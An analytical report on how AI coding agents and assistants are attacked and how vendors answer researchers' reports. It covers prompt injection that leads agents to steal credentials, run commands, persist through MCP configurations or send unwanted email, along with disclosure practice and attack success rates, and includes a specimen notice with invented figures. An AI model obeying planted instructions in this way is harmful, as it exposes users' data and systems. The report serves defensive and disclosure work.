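| Google Antigravity | A request for permission under the harmless name | Fixed in May 2026 |
| Claude Code | A request for permission under the harmless name | Outside the threat model |
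| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the change | Acknowledged, with no fix by publication |
| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged, with no fix by publication |

In one test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model's written reasoning identified the supposed settings file as a configuration file for the command shell. The user needed that information, but the confirmation prompt displayed only "Make this edit to project_settings.json?"

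Anthropic told Wiz that the attack fell outside its threat model because the user had confirmed trust in the project's folder and then approved the edit. Wiz calls this position coherent but objects that consent requires accurate information. Wiz is right, because a person can't take responsibility for changing a file that the prompt doesn't name. The earlier confirmation of trust adds little, since developers often open an unfamiliar project to find out what is in it. Fixing the flaw also didn't require a difficult trade-off between safety and usefulness, since an assistant can follow the link before asking, display the real destination, and otherwise work as before.

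Claude Code now does this, although the two companies disagree about when it started. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 onwards follow links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic replied that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz reported the flaw, after an internal review. Yet Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as the one affected. Perhaps the first warning missed Wiz's case, or one of the accounts is wrong. Anthropic told Wiz that the attack was outside its threat model, but by its own account it had already built a safeguard against this danger, so it evidently thought one was worth building.

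Wiz sells a monitoring product that detects the attack, so it gains from the publicity, but the fixes from Amazon, Google and Cursor support its finding.

### "This is intended behaviour"

An MCP server can run on a distant machine or on the same computer as the assistant. For local servers, MCP has a transport called STDIO, short for standard input and output, the channels that programs on one computer commonly use to exchange text. The assistant's software reads a command from a configuration file, runs it to start the server, and then communicates with the server over those channels. For an assistant that reads a calendar, the command might be "use Python to run the calendar server".

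In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this mechanism a critical flaw at the core of MCP. The official software kits for MCP do not check that the command starts an MCP server. If the command deletes files instead, the computer deletes them and then returns an error because no server has answered. Anyone who can write the configuration can therefore run any command on the machine.

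OX Security says it repeatedly urged Anthropic to change this, and that Anthropic declined because the behaviour was "expected". According to OX, Anthropic considers STDIO a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what goes into the command. OX objects that nothing in the kits warns developers of the danger, and that a single change by Anthropic would protect everyone who builds on the kits.

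OX's evidence is much stronger for some of its figures than for others. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms, which is direct proof that those six were vulnerable. They also counted more than 7,000 servers that anyone on the internet could reach, but an attacker may not be able to take over all of them. The report's figure of "up to" 200,000 vulnerable servers is an estimated upper limit. *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, an OX Security marketing sheet, omits "up to" and gives "200K+ exposed servers". It also mentions 50 million downloads under a headline that claims 150 million. Neither download figure measures how many systems are at risk, because one system may download the same package many times.

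The report also announces ten CVEs, but its table contains only nine distinct CVE numbers because two products share one. When OX published the table, it marked three of the ten products as patched, six only as "reported" and one with a warning.

Two of the platforms that OX broke into help show where the fault lies. Letta AI runs an online service for building agents. Its web page let users connect only to remote MCP servers, but the backend also accepted STDIO entries. OX's researchers logged in as ordinary users, altered a request on its way to the backend, and ran commands there. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, accepted STDIO entries without a login. OX found more than 915 copies of LangFlow on the public internet, although its makers had designed it for local use. OX reported the flaw on 11 January 2026 and did not receive a direct acknowledgement until 18 March.

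In both cases, an internet service let outsiders write a setting that only the machine's owner should control. STDIO's purpose is to run the command in that setting. That purpose is plain from the design, so Anthropic did not invent it after OX Security's report. OX comes close to conceding this in its technical account, which labels an example with a fixed command "intended behavior" and an example that takes the command from a user "bad practice". Programming languages have long had functions that run whatever command they receive, and a developer who passes a stranger's text to one has made a mistake in the application.

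Anthropic still has some responsibility for the default. Careful developers could already avoid SQL injection, but better defaults still helped to reduce it. OX suggests two changes to the MCP kits. A developer could list the permitted commands and let users choose from the list. Alternatively, the kits could refuse to run arbitrary commands until the developer switched on a setting with an alarming name. A determined or careless developer could still switch it on, but a reviewer could find it by searching the code. Both changes look like less work than finding the same mistake in one application after another.

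OX exaggerates in saying its proposed fix would protect everyone "instantly". Each application would need the new version of the kit, and some developers would switch the protection off because their users need to add commands. The way developers restrict commands also matters. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already permitted only certain programs, but OX got around the restriction in one step because one of those programs can launch others. A list of permitted commands is much safer if it also specifies exactly what can follow each program's name.

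In the attack on the coding assistant Windsurf, by contrast, the outsider had no access to the configuration. Text from a malicious website led Windsurf's agent to add an entry to its own MCP configuration file, and Windsurf ran the new command without asking the user. The fault was Windsurf's, because it let a model that reads web pages edit the file that specifies which programs start. OX says that Cursor and Claude Code were also vulnerable, but that only the attack on Windsurf required no action from the user.

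"Intended behaviour" is therefore an accurate description of STDIO, and most of the break-ins were the fault of particular applications. That doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have made the mistake harder to make. OX has a commercial reason to attribute the problem to MCP itself, because a flaw in MCP affects far more potential customers than a flaw in LangFlow would. The same report advertises new features in OX's products that detect unsafe uses of STDIO.

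### "This is a known issue"

Google released Antigravity, a program in which AI agents help write software, on 18 November 2025. Its terms of use said that it "is known to have certain security limitations", including data theft and unauthorised code execution, according to Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025). Researchers demonstrated both within days.

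Some of the flaws in Google's Antigravity were older than the product. Google had paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to Windsurf's code, and the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested Antigravity for flaws he had reported to Windsurf in May 2025. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, his account of the tests, describes five problems. By default, the model decided whether a command was safe to run without approval, and Antigravity never asked for approval before using an MCP tool. Rehberger also found ways past the model's refusals and argued that such refusals are not a security boundary.

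*Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) summarises a different attack by the security company PromptArmor. A web page contained instructions, in a one-pixel font, for the agent to collect passwords and code from the user's project and send them out through Antigravity's browser. The browser could visit only approved sites, but the default list included a public service on which anyone can record incoming requests.

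After reports began to arrive, Google published a page of known issues for bounty hunters and said it was working on fixes. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) quotes the page's two entries. The first was data theft through indirect prompt injection. Google wrote that the agent was cautious with sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement". The second was code execution through prompt injection when the user had left automatic commands on. Google asked researchers to file a report if an attack worked with them off. Google paid no reward for reports of the listed issues.

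Refusing to pay bounties for known flaws is sensible. If twenty people report the same flaw, Google learns nothing from the last nineteen. Anyone who read Google's list could also see that nothing enforced the agent's caution, which is franker than most product documentation. But while a vendor's knowledge of a flaw explains why a researcher won't be paid, it doesn't justify leaving customers without a fix. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes Google's approach as a disclaimer. Rehberger called the fixes relatively simple, and Google could have removed the public recording service from the list of approved sites without improving the model.

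Mindgard, an AI security company, received the "known issue" answer even for an attack that persisted after the user uninstalled and reinstalled Antigravity. It reported on 19 November 2025 that a software project could include a file of rules telling Antigravity's agent to replace the program's MCP configuration, which is stored outside the project. A command in the new configuration then ran every time Antigravity started. The attack worked with automatic commands off and the strictest review settings on.

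Google closed the report two days later with the message "we already know about this issue" and the status "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". These answers contradict each other, because Google had said that it was working on the known issues, and a vendor has no reason to fix behaviour that it intended. Willison quotes another researcher who had shown that Antigravity could leak data through images, and Google told that researcher too that the behaviour was intended. A customer could not have told from these replies whether to expect a fix.

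Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the entry on data theft from one route to "multiple vectors" and leaks "by other means". The new wording still did not mention code that survives reinstallation. Google then passed the report to its product team and said the flaw did not initially seem severe enough for a reward. Mindgard's account, last updated on 8 December 2025, does not record a final decision.

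Mindgard argues that its attack is not prompt injection because Antigravity treats rules files as trusted instructions. This objection is weak, because an outsider wrote the rules and the model followed them, which is prompt injection as most people use the term. Mindgard's other objections are convincing. Google had invited reports of code execution with automatic commands off, and Mindgard had submitted one. The fix also did not depend on the model, because ordinary software can prevent an agent from writing outside the project. Antigravity already had a setting for this, but Mindgard found that it had no effect.

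Google couldn't easily have cited the user's permission as a reason not to fix the flaw. Antigravity asks whether the user trusts a project, but its AI features don't work if the user says no. Users must agree before they can use those features, so their agreement is weak evidence that they trust the project.

Google treated a similar report from Pillar Security differently. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a flaw in Antigravity's tool for finding files by name. The tool passed the agent's search text to a standard search program without checking it. That program treats text beginning with a hyphen as an option, and one of its options runs other software on the files it finds. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent save a file of commands and then run them through a file search. Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest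 configuration, did not prevent this because the search tool ran before Secure Mode's checks on commands.

Pillar reported the flaw on 7 January 2026. Google accepted the report on 24 January, marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February and awarded a bounty in March. Lisichkin traces the flaw to two ordinary omissions. Antigravity did not check that the search text contained only a search pattern, and it did not tell the search program where the options ended. Engineers can correct both without making the model better at resisting planted instructions. The fix blocked one attack route but did not remove the weakness that Google lists as a known issue.

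Mindgard's flaw was similar in that a planted instruction reached a part of the software that should have blocked it. This suggests that "prompt injection" is too broad a category for deciding which reports to reject. Nearly every attack on an agent involves prompt injection, including attacks that a vendor could stop with a few lines of ordinary code. If researchers expect a vendor to reject anything that starts with an injection, they have less reason to report the flaws the vendor could fix.

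Google has given other answers about Antigravity since then. It fixed the symbolic-link flaw that Wiz reported. Lumia Security's *The Space Race* says Google dismissed another report because its policy excludes attacks that happen only on the user's own machine, a threat-model argument. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* described two more findings by Pillar. Google accepted both as valid but lowered their severity because they were hard to exploit, and did not patch them. Intel gave a similar answer about Spectre. Difficulty of exploitation is at least a more useful reason than "we already know", because other researchers can test it.

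Google's Gemini assistant shows how much a vendor can do about a weakness it can't remove from the model. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* acknowledges that "no detector catches every injection attempt", so fixed rules outside the model limit which addresses Gemini can open or send information to. By default, Gemini also browses and runs code on isolated machines in Google's cloud. A coding program on a developer's computer can't use all of these protections, but similar rules on outgoing links would address the kind of theft PromptArmor demonstrated.

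### What counts as an AI vulnerability

Bounty rules are one of the few places where a vendor states in advance which AI flaws it will treat as security problems. Google (2023) excluded issues it already knew about and harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already made possible, such as finding a flaw that a public code scanner would also find. Google later announced a separate AI bounty programme in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, after paying more than $430,000 for AI-related reports.

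Press accounts of Google's new AI bug bounty programme seem to disagree about prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. Google says a bounty programme is the wrong format for "content-related issues" and wants users to report them through the products themselves. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, however, lists prompt injections among the vulnerabilities covered. The highest of the programme's eight categories is for attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", and rewards reach $20,000 before bonuses.

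The two accounts are compatible if Google pays for the effect of an attack and not for the injection itself. Making Gemini write something rude would be a content issue, but making it delete a user's files would be a security flaw. Pillar's bounty fits this reading, since Pillar submitted its report to the AI programme with a prompt injection as the demonstration. The distinction makes sense for agents because the harm they can do depends on their tools. But Google can still reject a report with a serious effect by calling it a known issue, as it first did with Mindgard's.

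Anthropic's replies to LayerX and Wiz suggest a different test, based mainly on whether the user gave permission. Suppose a stranger's email leads the insurance company's assistant to send out a customer's file. A vendor that judged reports by their effect would call this a vulnerability, unless it was already on a list of known issues. A vendor that judged by permission could answer the same report by saying that the insurer had connected the inbox to the customer database and allowed the assistant to send messages unprompted.

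The number of vulnerabilities a vendor acknowledges therefore depends partly on how it defines one, and a product may have a short list because its vendor rejects more reports. Accepted reports may not appear on any public list either, since researchers have earned bounties for flaws in AI agents on GitHub that never received a CVE.

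## How vendors tell customers about flaws that stay open

An insurer can limit the harm from an open flaw in its email assistant if it knows which functions the flaw affects and which settings reduce the risk. How much of this it learns depends on the channel the vendor uses to tell customers about the flaw.

| Channel | Whom it reaches | What it reveals | What an operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
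| Blog post or other public statement | People who follow the news | A class of attack has no complete fix | Decide whether to buy the product |
| Label in the product | Whoever opens the settings screen | One feature carries extra risk | Leave the feature off or limit it |
| Note in the documentation | Whoever reads the page after the note appears | The conditions in which the product is unsafe | Change the setup |
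| Security advisory with a CVE | Security teams, through their scanners | Affected versions, severity and remedy | Find every affected copy and track it |
| Machine-readable status notice | Security software | Whether a listed flaw affects a particular product | Sort affected products from unaffected ones automatically |

The last two fit the routine security teams already follow for ordinary software, so an operator can act on them even if nobody notices a blog post.

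### OpenAI's general warning about Atlas

Few vendors say plainly that a product they are promoting has a flaw that may stay open. OpenAI did so for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent mode in which a language model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025), the company wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

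OpenAI illustrated the danger with an attack on Atlas. An email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent found the email, treated its instructions as authoritative, and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

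An automated attacker found this attack. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained to write injections, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success. Before settling on an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the browser agent would reason and act. The model can then revise the draft and test it again, several times if necessary. Outsiders don't have this advantage because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning. According to OpenAI, the attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not come up in human testing or outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

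This is good evidence that OpenAI looks hard for attacks, but it doesn't show how well the agent now resists them. The post gives no attack success rate for the old version or the new one, although vendors publish such figures in some system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Customers therefore can't tell how many attempts an attacker would need. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, made a related criticism to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, saying that such testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". OpenAI claims only that its work makes attacks harder and more expensive, so he and OpenAI disagree less about the flaw than about whether the product is worth the risk.

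OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, check its confirmation requests carefully, and give it specific tasks. The first and third would have done little against the attack in OpenAI's own demonstration, because the user had asked for something specific and the agent presumably needed access to the inbox to do it. Only a confirmation request could have stopped the letter. OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask before sending an email, but it doesn't mention a request in its description of the demonstration.

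The post gives companies a useful reason for caution when deciding whether to let staff use Atlas. Companies that already use it learn that some risk will remain, but not how much or which of their tasks are most exposed.

### Labels on risky features

OpenAI's next warning appeared closer to the point where users decide whether to use a feature. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 13 February, announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for what it called a "short list" of existing features in ChatGPT, Atlas and the coding assistant Codex. It also introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts connections to the outside world.

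One example OpenAI gives of a labelled feature is network access for Codex. Turning it on lets the assistant look up documentation online, but also exposes it to whatever strangers have written there. The settings screen carries the label and explains what the change does, what risks it brings and when it is appropriate. It also lets the developer limit Codex to approved sites and certain kinds of request. The warning works well here because developers can reduce the risk on the same screen where they read about it.

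Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's help page, *Elevated Risk labels*, lists the features that carry the label, so a security team would have to look for them screen by screen. An employee may never see the label if an administrator turned the feature on. On the help page, OpenAI describes the risks as ones that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations", and says prompt injection is the most common. Its standard warranties don't cover labelled features. OpenAI gives no measure of the risk, so "elevated" could describe very different chances of an attack succeeding.

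OpenAI decides when to remove a label. In February it said it would do so once security advances had "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". In the September 2026 version of its help page, it says only that it "may" remove a label once it judges the risks reasonably mitigated. Neither page gives criteria for that judgment. If a label disappears, customers won't know whether OpenAI has blocked a route, trained a more resistant model or decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. As long as the model has no complete fix, removing a label can't mean the weakness is gone, but many users will probably think it does.

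### Quiet changes to coding agents

A vendor can also change a product without announcing that it had a flaw. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and review code, runs automated jobs through a service called GitHub Actions. Some projects use these jobs to run an AI agent that reviews proposed code changes or handles reported problems. Outsiders can submit both, so the agent reads text written by strangers. The job may also hold credentials, such as the key through which model use is billed and a token that gives access to the project.

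In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan described an attack on three such agents, which he called "Comment and Control". ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account. Instructions planted in a proposed change or a problem report made the agent collect the job's credentials and publish them on GitHub, where the attacker could read them. Guan first found the flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University to show that Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent had it too.

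SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported that all three companies confirmed the findings and paid bounties. Google paid $1,337, GitHub $500 and Anthropic $100, although Anthropic rated the flaw critical and raised its CVSS score from 9.3 to 9.4 after asking whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that none of the companies assigned a CVE or published a security advisory. Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and paid in November, about five months before Guan told the public.

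The changes were partial. Anthropic blocked one system command Guan had used to find the credentials. He says another command gives the same result, though he told SecurityWeek he hadn't attempted a full bypass. Google added defensive instructions to the text Gemini receives with every task but didn't change the agent's tools. Both vendors could have removed tools the job didn't need.

GitHub at first closed the report, saying it could not reproduce the flaw, which it called a known issue without significant risk. Guan replied with evidence from the product's code that GitHub had built a filter to keep these credentials from the agent. GitHub then reopened the report, called the flaw a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions. If GitHub already knew of the limitation, it could have told its customers.

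Anthropic told Guan that its *Claude Code Security Review* tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and added a warning to the documentation. In the instructions, the company advises using the tool only on trusted changes and requiring approval before it runs on anything from an external contributor. This is better than a general statement about language models because it identifies the unsafe condition and the setting that avoids it. But it mainly helps people setting up the tool for the first time, because someone who set it up in September 2025 has little reason to read the instructions again.

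Customers whose GitHub projects are pinned to one exact version of a tool are the easiest to miss. The sample setup in Anthropic's instructions runs the newest code, so a project that copied it would have automatically received the change that blocked the command. But security guides often recommend pinning, so that an attacker who takes over the tool's source can't add hostile code to the project. A project that follows this advice keeps the old version until someone updates it, and without a CVE or advisory, a scanner won't flag that version.

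Not every project that used these tools was exposed. Guan notes that GitHub by default withholds credentials from jobs started by changes that outsiders submit from their own copies of a project, although some projects override this. The attack on Copilot also needed someone at the project to assign the planted problem to the agent. None of these accounts identifies a victim. But a project's maintainers can't check whether it is exposed until they know about the attack. Staying quiet also did little to keep the flaw secret, because an attacker could read Anthropic's change in the tool's public code and work out what it was for.

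### Formal notices for a flaw without a patch

Existing standards don't prevent a vendor from publishing a notice before it has a patch. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, describes what an advisory should contain, including the affected products, the impact, the severity and the remedy. It defines remediation to include changes that mitigate a flaw as well as those that remove it. A vendor can also publish before any remedy is ready, for example when the flaw is already public. In November 2025, Anthropic had most of the material for such an advisory: a severity score, a tool it knew was affected and a setting that would reduce exposure. The ISO standard is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding.

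A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) notice presents part of this information in machine-readable form. It links a product to an identified flaw and gives one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A vendor that chooses "affected" must also say what the customer should do. VEX was designed partly to reduce false alarms, since a program may contain a component with a known flaw but never use the dangerous part. Vendors can also use it to report an open flaw. For example, the vendor of the insurer's assistant could mark it as affected and tell customers to limit outgoing email.

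Under VEX, a vendor can instead list a product as not affected if built-in protections prevent an attacker from exploiting the flaw. A vendor might be tempted to claim this because its assistant has an injection filter, but the claim would be wrong if the filter only lowered the attack success rate. It could be right for one particular harm if ordinary software completely blocked the route to it. A VEX notice also needs an identifier for the flaw. A vendor can create its own, but most security tools look for a CVE.

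Numbering authorities, many of which are vendors, issue CVE identifiers for security flaws. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, they should do so whether or not a fix exists, and they must not base the decision solely on a product's use of AI. They should also disclose a flaw and give it a CVE if people outside the vendor need to act or assess their risk. Comment and Control meets this condition because each project had to check its own settings. The current rules took effect after Guan's disclosure, so they aren't evidence that the vendors broke a rule in April.

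A vendor that is a numbering authority for its own products gets the first chance to assign a CVE identifier, but it can't veto one. If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising authority must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct someone else to assign the CVE. When a vendor is unwilling to request a CVE, researchers can also go to MITRE, the American non-profit that acts as the assigner of last resort. The vendor can dispute the entry, which then shows readers the dispute and the explanation. Someone has to start this procedure, and Guan's account doesn't mention a request for a CVE.

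The rules also give vendors some grounds for refusing a CVE. Bypassing a defence that everyone knows is imperfect usually shouldn't count as a new vulnerability, so a researcher shouldn't expect a CVE for each new wording that evades an injection filter. Numbering authorities may also decide that a default setting isn't a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known. Anthropic could point to its warning, but it added this after Guan's report, and a single note in the setup instructions hardly makes a danger widely known. Anthropic's own rating of 9.4 also counts against refusal, since under the rules others should generally accept a vendor's finding that its product has a vulnerability.

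### Whether another entry would inform anyone

The best objection to CVEs for prompt injection is that every language model has the flaw. An entry for models that may follow planted instructions would match almost every AI product, list no safe version and stay open indefinitely. Scanners would raise the same alarm everywhere, and security teams would learn to ignore it. Another catalogue, Common Weakness Enumeration, already covers the general problem, because it classifies types of weakness rather than flaws in particular products. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, keeps a copy of the entry on prompt injection, *CWE 1427*.

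Extra entries also take time to process. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports an average of 174 new CVEs a day in 2026, up from 132 a year earlier. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants described backlogs and burnout caused partly by the number of reports that AI tools had produced. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out there that a CVE identifies a flaw but doesn't indicate whether an organisation should deal with it first. Entries that no customer can act on make it harder for organisations to decide which flaws to prioritise.

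This objection is convincing for the weakness in the model, but much less so for a flaw in a particular product. CIRCL also lists a CVE for prompt injection in GitLab, a software development platform. The entry gives three ranges of affected versions, and customers running an affected version can update to 17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2. The language model may still follow planted instructions after the update, but customers know which copies of GitLab need attention. The entry also includes an assessment by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which helps customers decide how quickly to act. It records no known exploitation but rates the potential technical impact as total.

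The CVE rules contain a test that separates the two cases fairly well. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functions, each gets its own CVE if there was a secure way to use those functions; otherwise a single CVE covers them all. A coding agent that reads strangers' text can be safe from credential theft if its developer keeps the credentials and unnecessary tools away from the model, so the three agents in Comment and Control should have separate entries. No comparable precaution can guarantee that a model will summarize a hostile document accurately. A single entry for that weakness would fit the rule, but customers would learn little from it that they couldn't learn from the catalogue of weakness types.

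The people who run the CVE system have been moving towards this distinction but have not settled it. At the 1 October meeting of the CVE Board (2025), a working group presented a draft guide on when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should receive CVEs, and stressed that most problems arise in the applications built on models rather than in the models. The board also heard that the group's survey on when to assign CVEs had produced "surprisingly mixed results". Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, also considered it unclear whether the system could capture AI flaws adequately.

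Hosted products are a harder case. GitHub runs Copilot Agent as a service, so customers have no old copy to replace and a version number would mean little to them. They could still protect themselves by reading the hidden parts of a problem report before assigning it to the agent, and an advisory could tell them to do so even if a CVE added nothing. The case for some form of notice is strong when customers can take a precaution, but the case for a CVE depends more on whether scanners can find the affected product.

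### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Before a vendor can warn its customers about a flaw, someone has to find it and report it to the right people. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that the systems for reporting AI flaws are far less developed than those for ordinary software. They proposed that researchers use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, and that vendors run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. They also proposed a shared system for passing each report to every company it might affect.

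The proposed standard report form matters to customers as well as researchers. It records which versions of a system are affected, what policy the flaw violates and how prevalent the problem is. A vendor that received these facts in every report would have much of what it needs to write a customer notice. The proposal covers safety problems as well as security flaws, so it would include reports that a conventional bounty programme might reject as content issues.

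Sharing reports among vendors would have helped with Comment and Control. The same attack pattern worked against products from three companies, but according to Guan's account, each company received a separate report. He knew of the connection because he and his colleagues had tested all three products. A vendor that saw only its own report could easily have treated the flaw as a mistake in its own product, and makers of similar agents would not have learned of it until April. However, each additional recipient could leak the details before anyone has reduced the risk. A coordinator could limit this danger by sending the full attack only to vendors with a similar product.

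Adoption since 2025 has been uneven. Google's AI bounty programme doesn't cover content issues. The CVE rules no longer allow refusals based only on the use of AI, but they still cover only security. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, speaking for CISA in 2026, called for AI companies to work more closely with the CVE Program. SecurityWeek has since listed her as Anthropic's new head of vulnerability disclosure. These steps bring AI companies closer to the existing system for software flaws, but they don't create the shared channel that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Vendors can still accept and pay for a report without telling customers anything.

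### A specimen notice for the email assistant

A notice for the insurer's assistant would need to describe a flaw that the vendor can reduce but not remove. It should name the functions at risk, because an operator can't tell from the term "prompt injection" alone what to switch off. It should give the number and kind of attempts behind any success rate, and explain how each safe setting limits ordinary use. The vendor can do all this without publishing the text of a working attack. The product, figures and dates below are invented.

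| Item | Notice to customers |
|---|---|
| Flaw and status | Text in an incoming email can steer the assistant. No complete fix is known. |
| Affected functions | Email summaries, drafted replies and record searches in versions 4.0 to 4.6 |
| Conditions | A handler asks the assistant to read an email from outside the company, and the assistant can search all customer records and send messages without approval. The attacker needs no account, and the handler doesn't have to click on anything. |
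| Possible harm | The assistant sends a customer's file to the attacker or gives the handler a false summary. |
| Measured rate, default settings | In September 2026, testers obtained a customer's file in 12 of 200 scenarios (6%). They had up to ten attempts per scenario and could revise the email after each failure. Their first attempt succeeded in 2 of 200 scenarios (1%). |
| Safe settings | Limit record searches to the customer whose claim is open. Require approval for messages to addresses outside the company's records. |
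| Measured rate, safe settings | Testers obtained another customer's file in 0 of 200 scenarios. Ordinary software enforces both settings. They still produced a false summary in 18 of 200 scenarios (9%), with up to ten attempts at each. |
| Cost of the settings | Handlers must approve the first message to each new garage or doctor, and can't search across several customers' claims. |
| Review date | 7 January 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes the model or learns of a successful attack on a customer |

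The insurer needs both settings. An attacker may be a policyholder whose address is already in the company's records, so a check on outgoing addresses wouldn't stop the assistant from sending him someone else's file. The limit on searches keeps that file out of reach. The assistant can still write false summaries with both settings on, so the notice can't call the flaw fixed, and a handler should read the original email before approving a large payment.

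The insurer's security team could keep its ticket for this flaw open until the review date, record which settings it has applied, and compare the new rate with the old one when the vendor updates the notice. If the vendor also issued an identifier and a VEX notice marked "affected", the team's software could find every office still running a version that is vulnerable with its default settings, but someone would have to check which settings each office uses.

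## How the remaining risk is measured

The specimen notice gives two success rates for the same flaw under the same default settings: 1% of scenarios at the first attempt and 6% within ten. Real figures can differ far more and still both be correct. Gray Swan, an American company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, has run public contests in which people attack agents from the leading AI companies. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports a 100% attack success rate for one of these contests, but also one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. The first figure evidently counts agents, all of which failed at least once, and the second counts chats.

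### What the percentage counts

The rate per attempt is the share of all attack attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A scenario might be an assistant that is summarising an inbox and can also send email. If every scenario gets the same number of attempts, the rate per scenario can't be lower than the rate per attempt, and it is often much higher.

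Anthropic published the attack success rate per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a browser agent. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and adapted its attacks as it went. With Anthropic's newest safeguards on, 1.4% of attempts succeeded, an average of 1.4 per environment if the attacker used all 100. The same rate could result from one or two successes in every environment or from dozens in a few and none in the rest, and an operator would want to know which.

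The same test shows that the figure for a model alone can differ greatly from the figure for the whole product. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attempts succeeded. Anthropic's older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, and the newer ones to 1.4%, so most of the protection came from software around the model. Those safeguards belong to Anthropic's own browser product. The insurer couldn't assume that another vendor's assistant had them, even if it used the same model.

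The measured risk also depends on the agent's task, so a vendor could truthfully give customers very different figures for the same model. In a constrained coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks without any safeguards, according to VentureBeat's account of its system card. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, with extended thinking on, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time.

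Finally, a test can replay a fixed list of attacks or let the attacker change an attack when it fails. A fixed list takes little effort to run and allows a fair comparison between two models. But it contains only known attacks, and the vendor may have trained the model on similar ones.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker who can send one email can usually send more. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so that the chance of failure is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

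*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 1%, this gives 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for ten and 63.4% for a hundred.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so repetition alone can help an attacker. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that in a 2025 contest held by the security company Pangea, failed attempts could succeed when repeated with identical text. Real attempts still aren't independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99, its average success rate is 1%. After a hundred attempts at each scenario, the attacker has still broken only 1% of them, while the formula for independent attempts gives 63.4%.

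The same bias occurs in less extreme cases. Each further increase in *p* adds less to *P*, because an attacker who has already succeeded gains nothing by succeeding again. So if *p* varies between scenarios but stays constant within each one, putting the average *p* into the formula overstates the share of scenarios that the attacker will break.

Published results fit this pattern. On a Gray Swan benchmark, 4.7% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, so the formula predicts a success rate of 38.2% after ten attempts and 99.2% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For attacks on Opus 4.6 while it controls a screen, the formula predicts practically certain success within 200 attempts, but VentureBeat reports a success rate of 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

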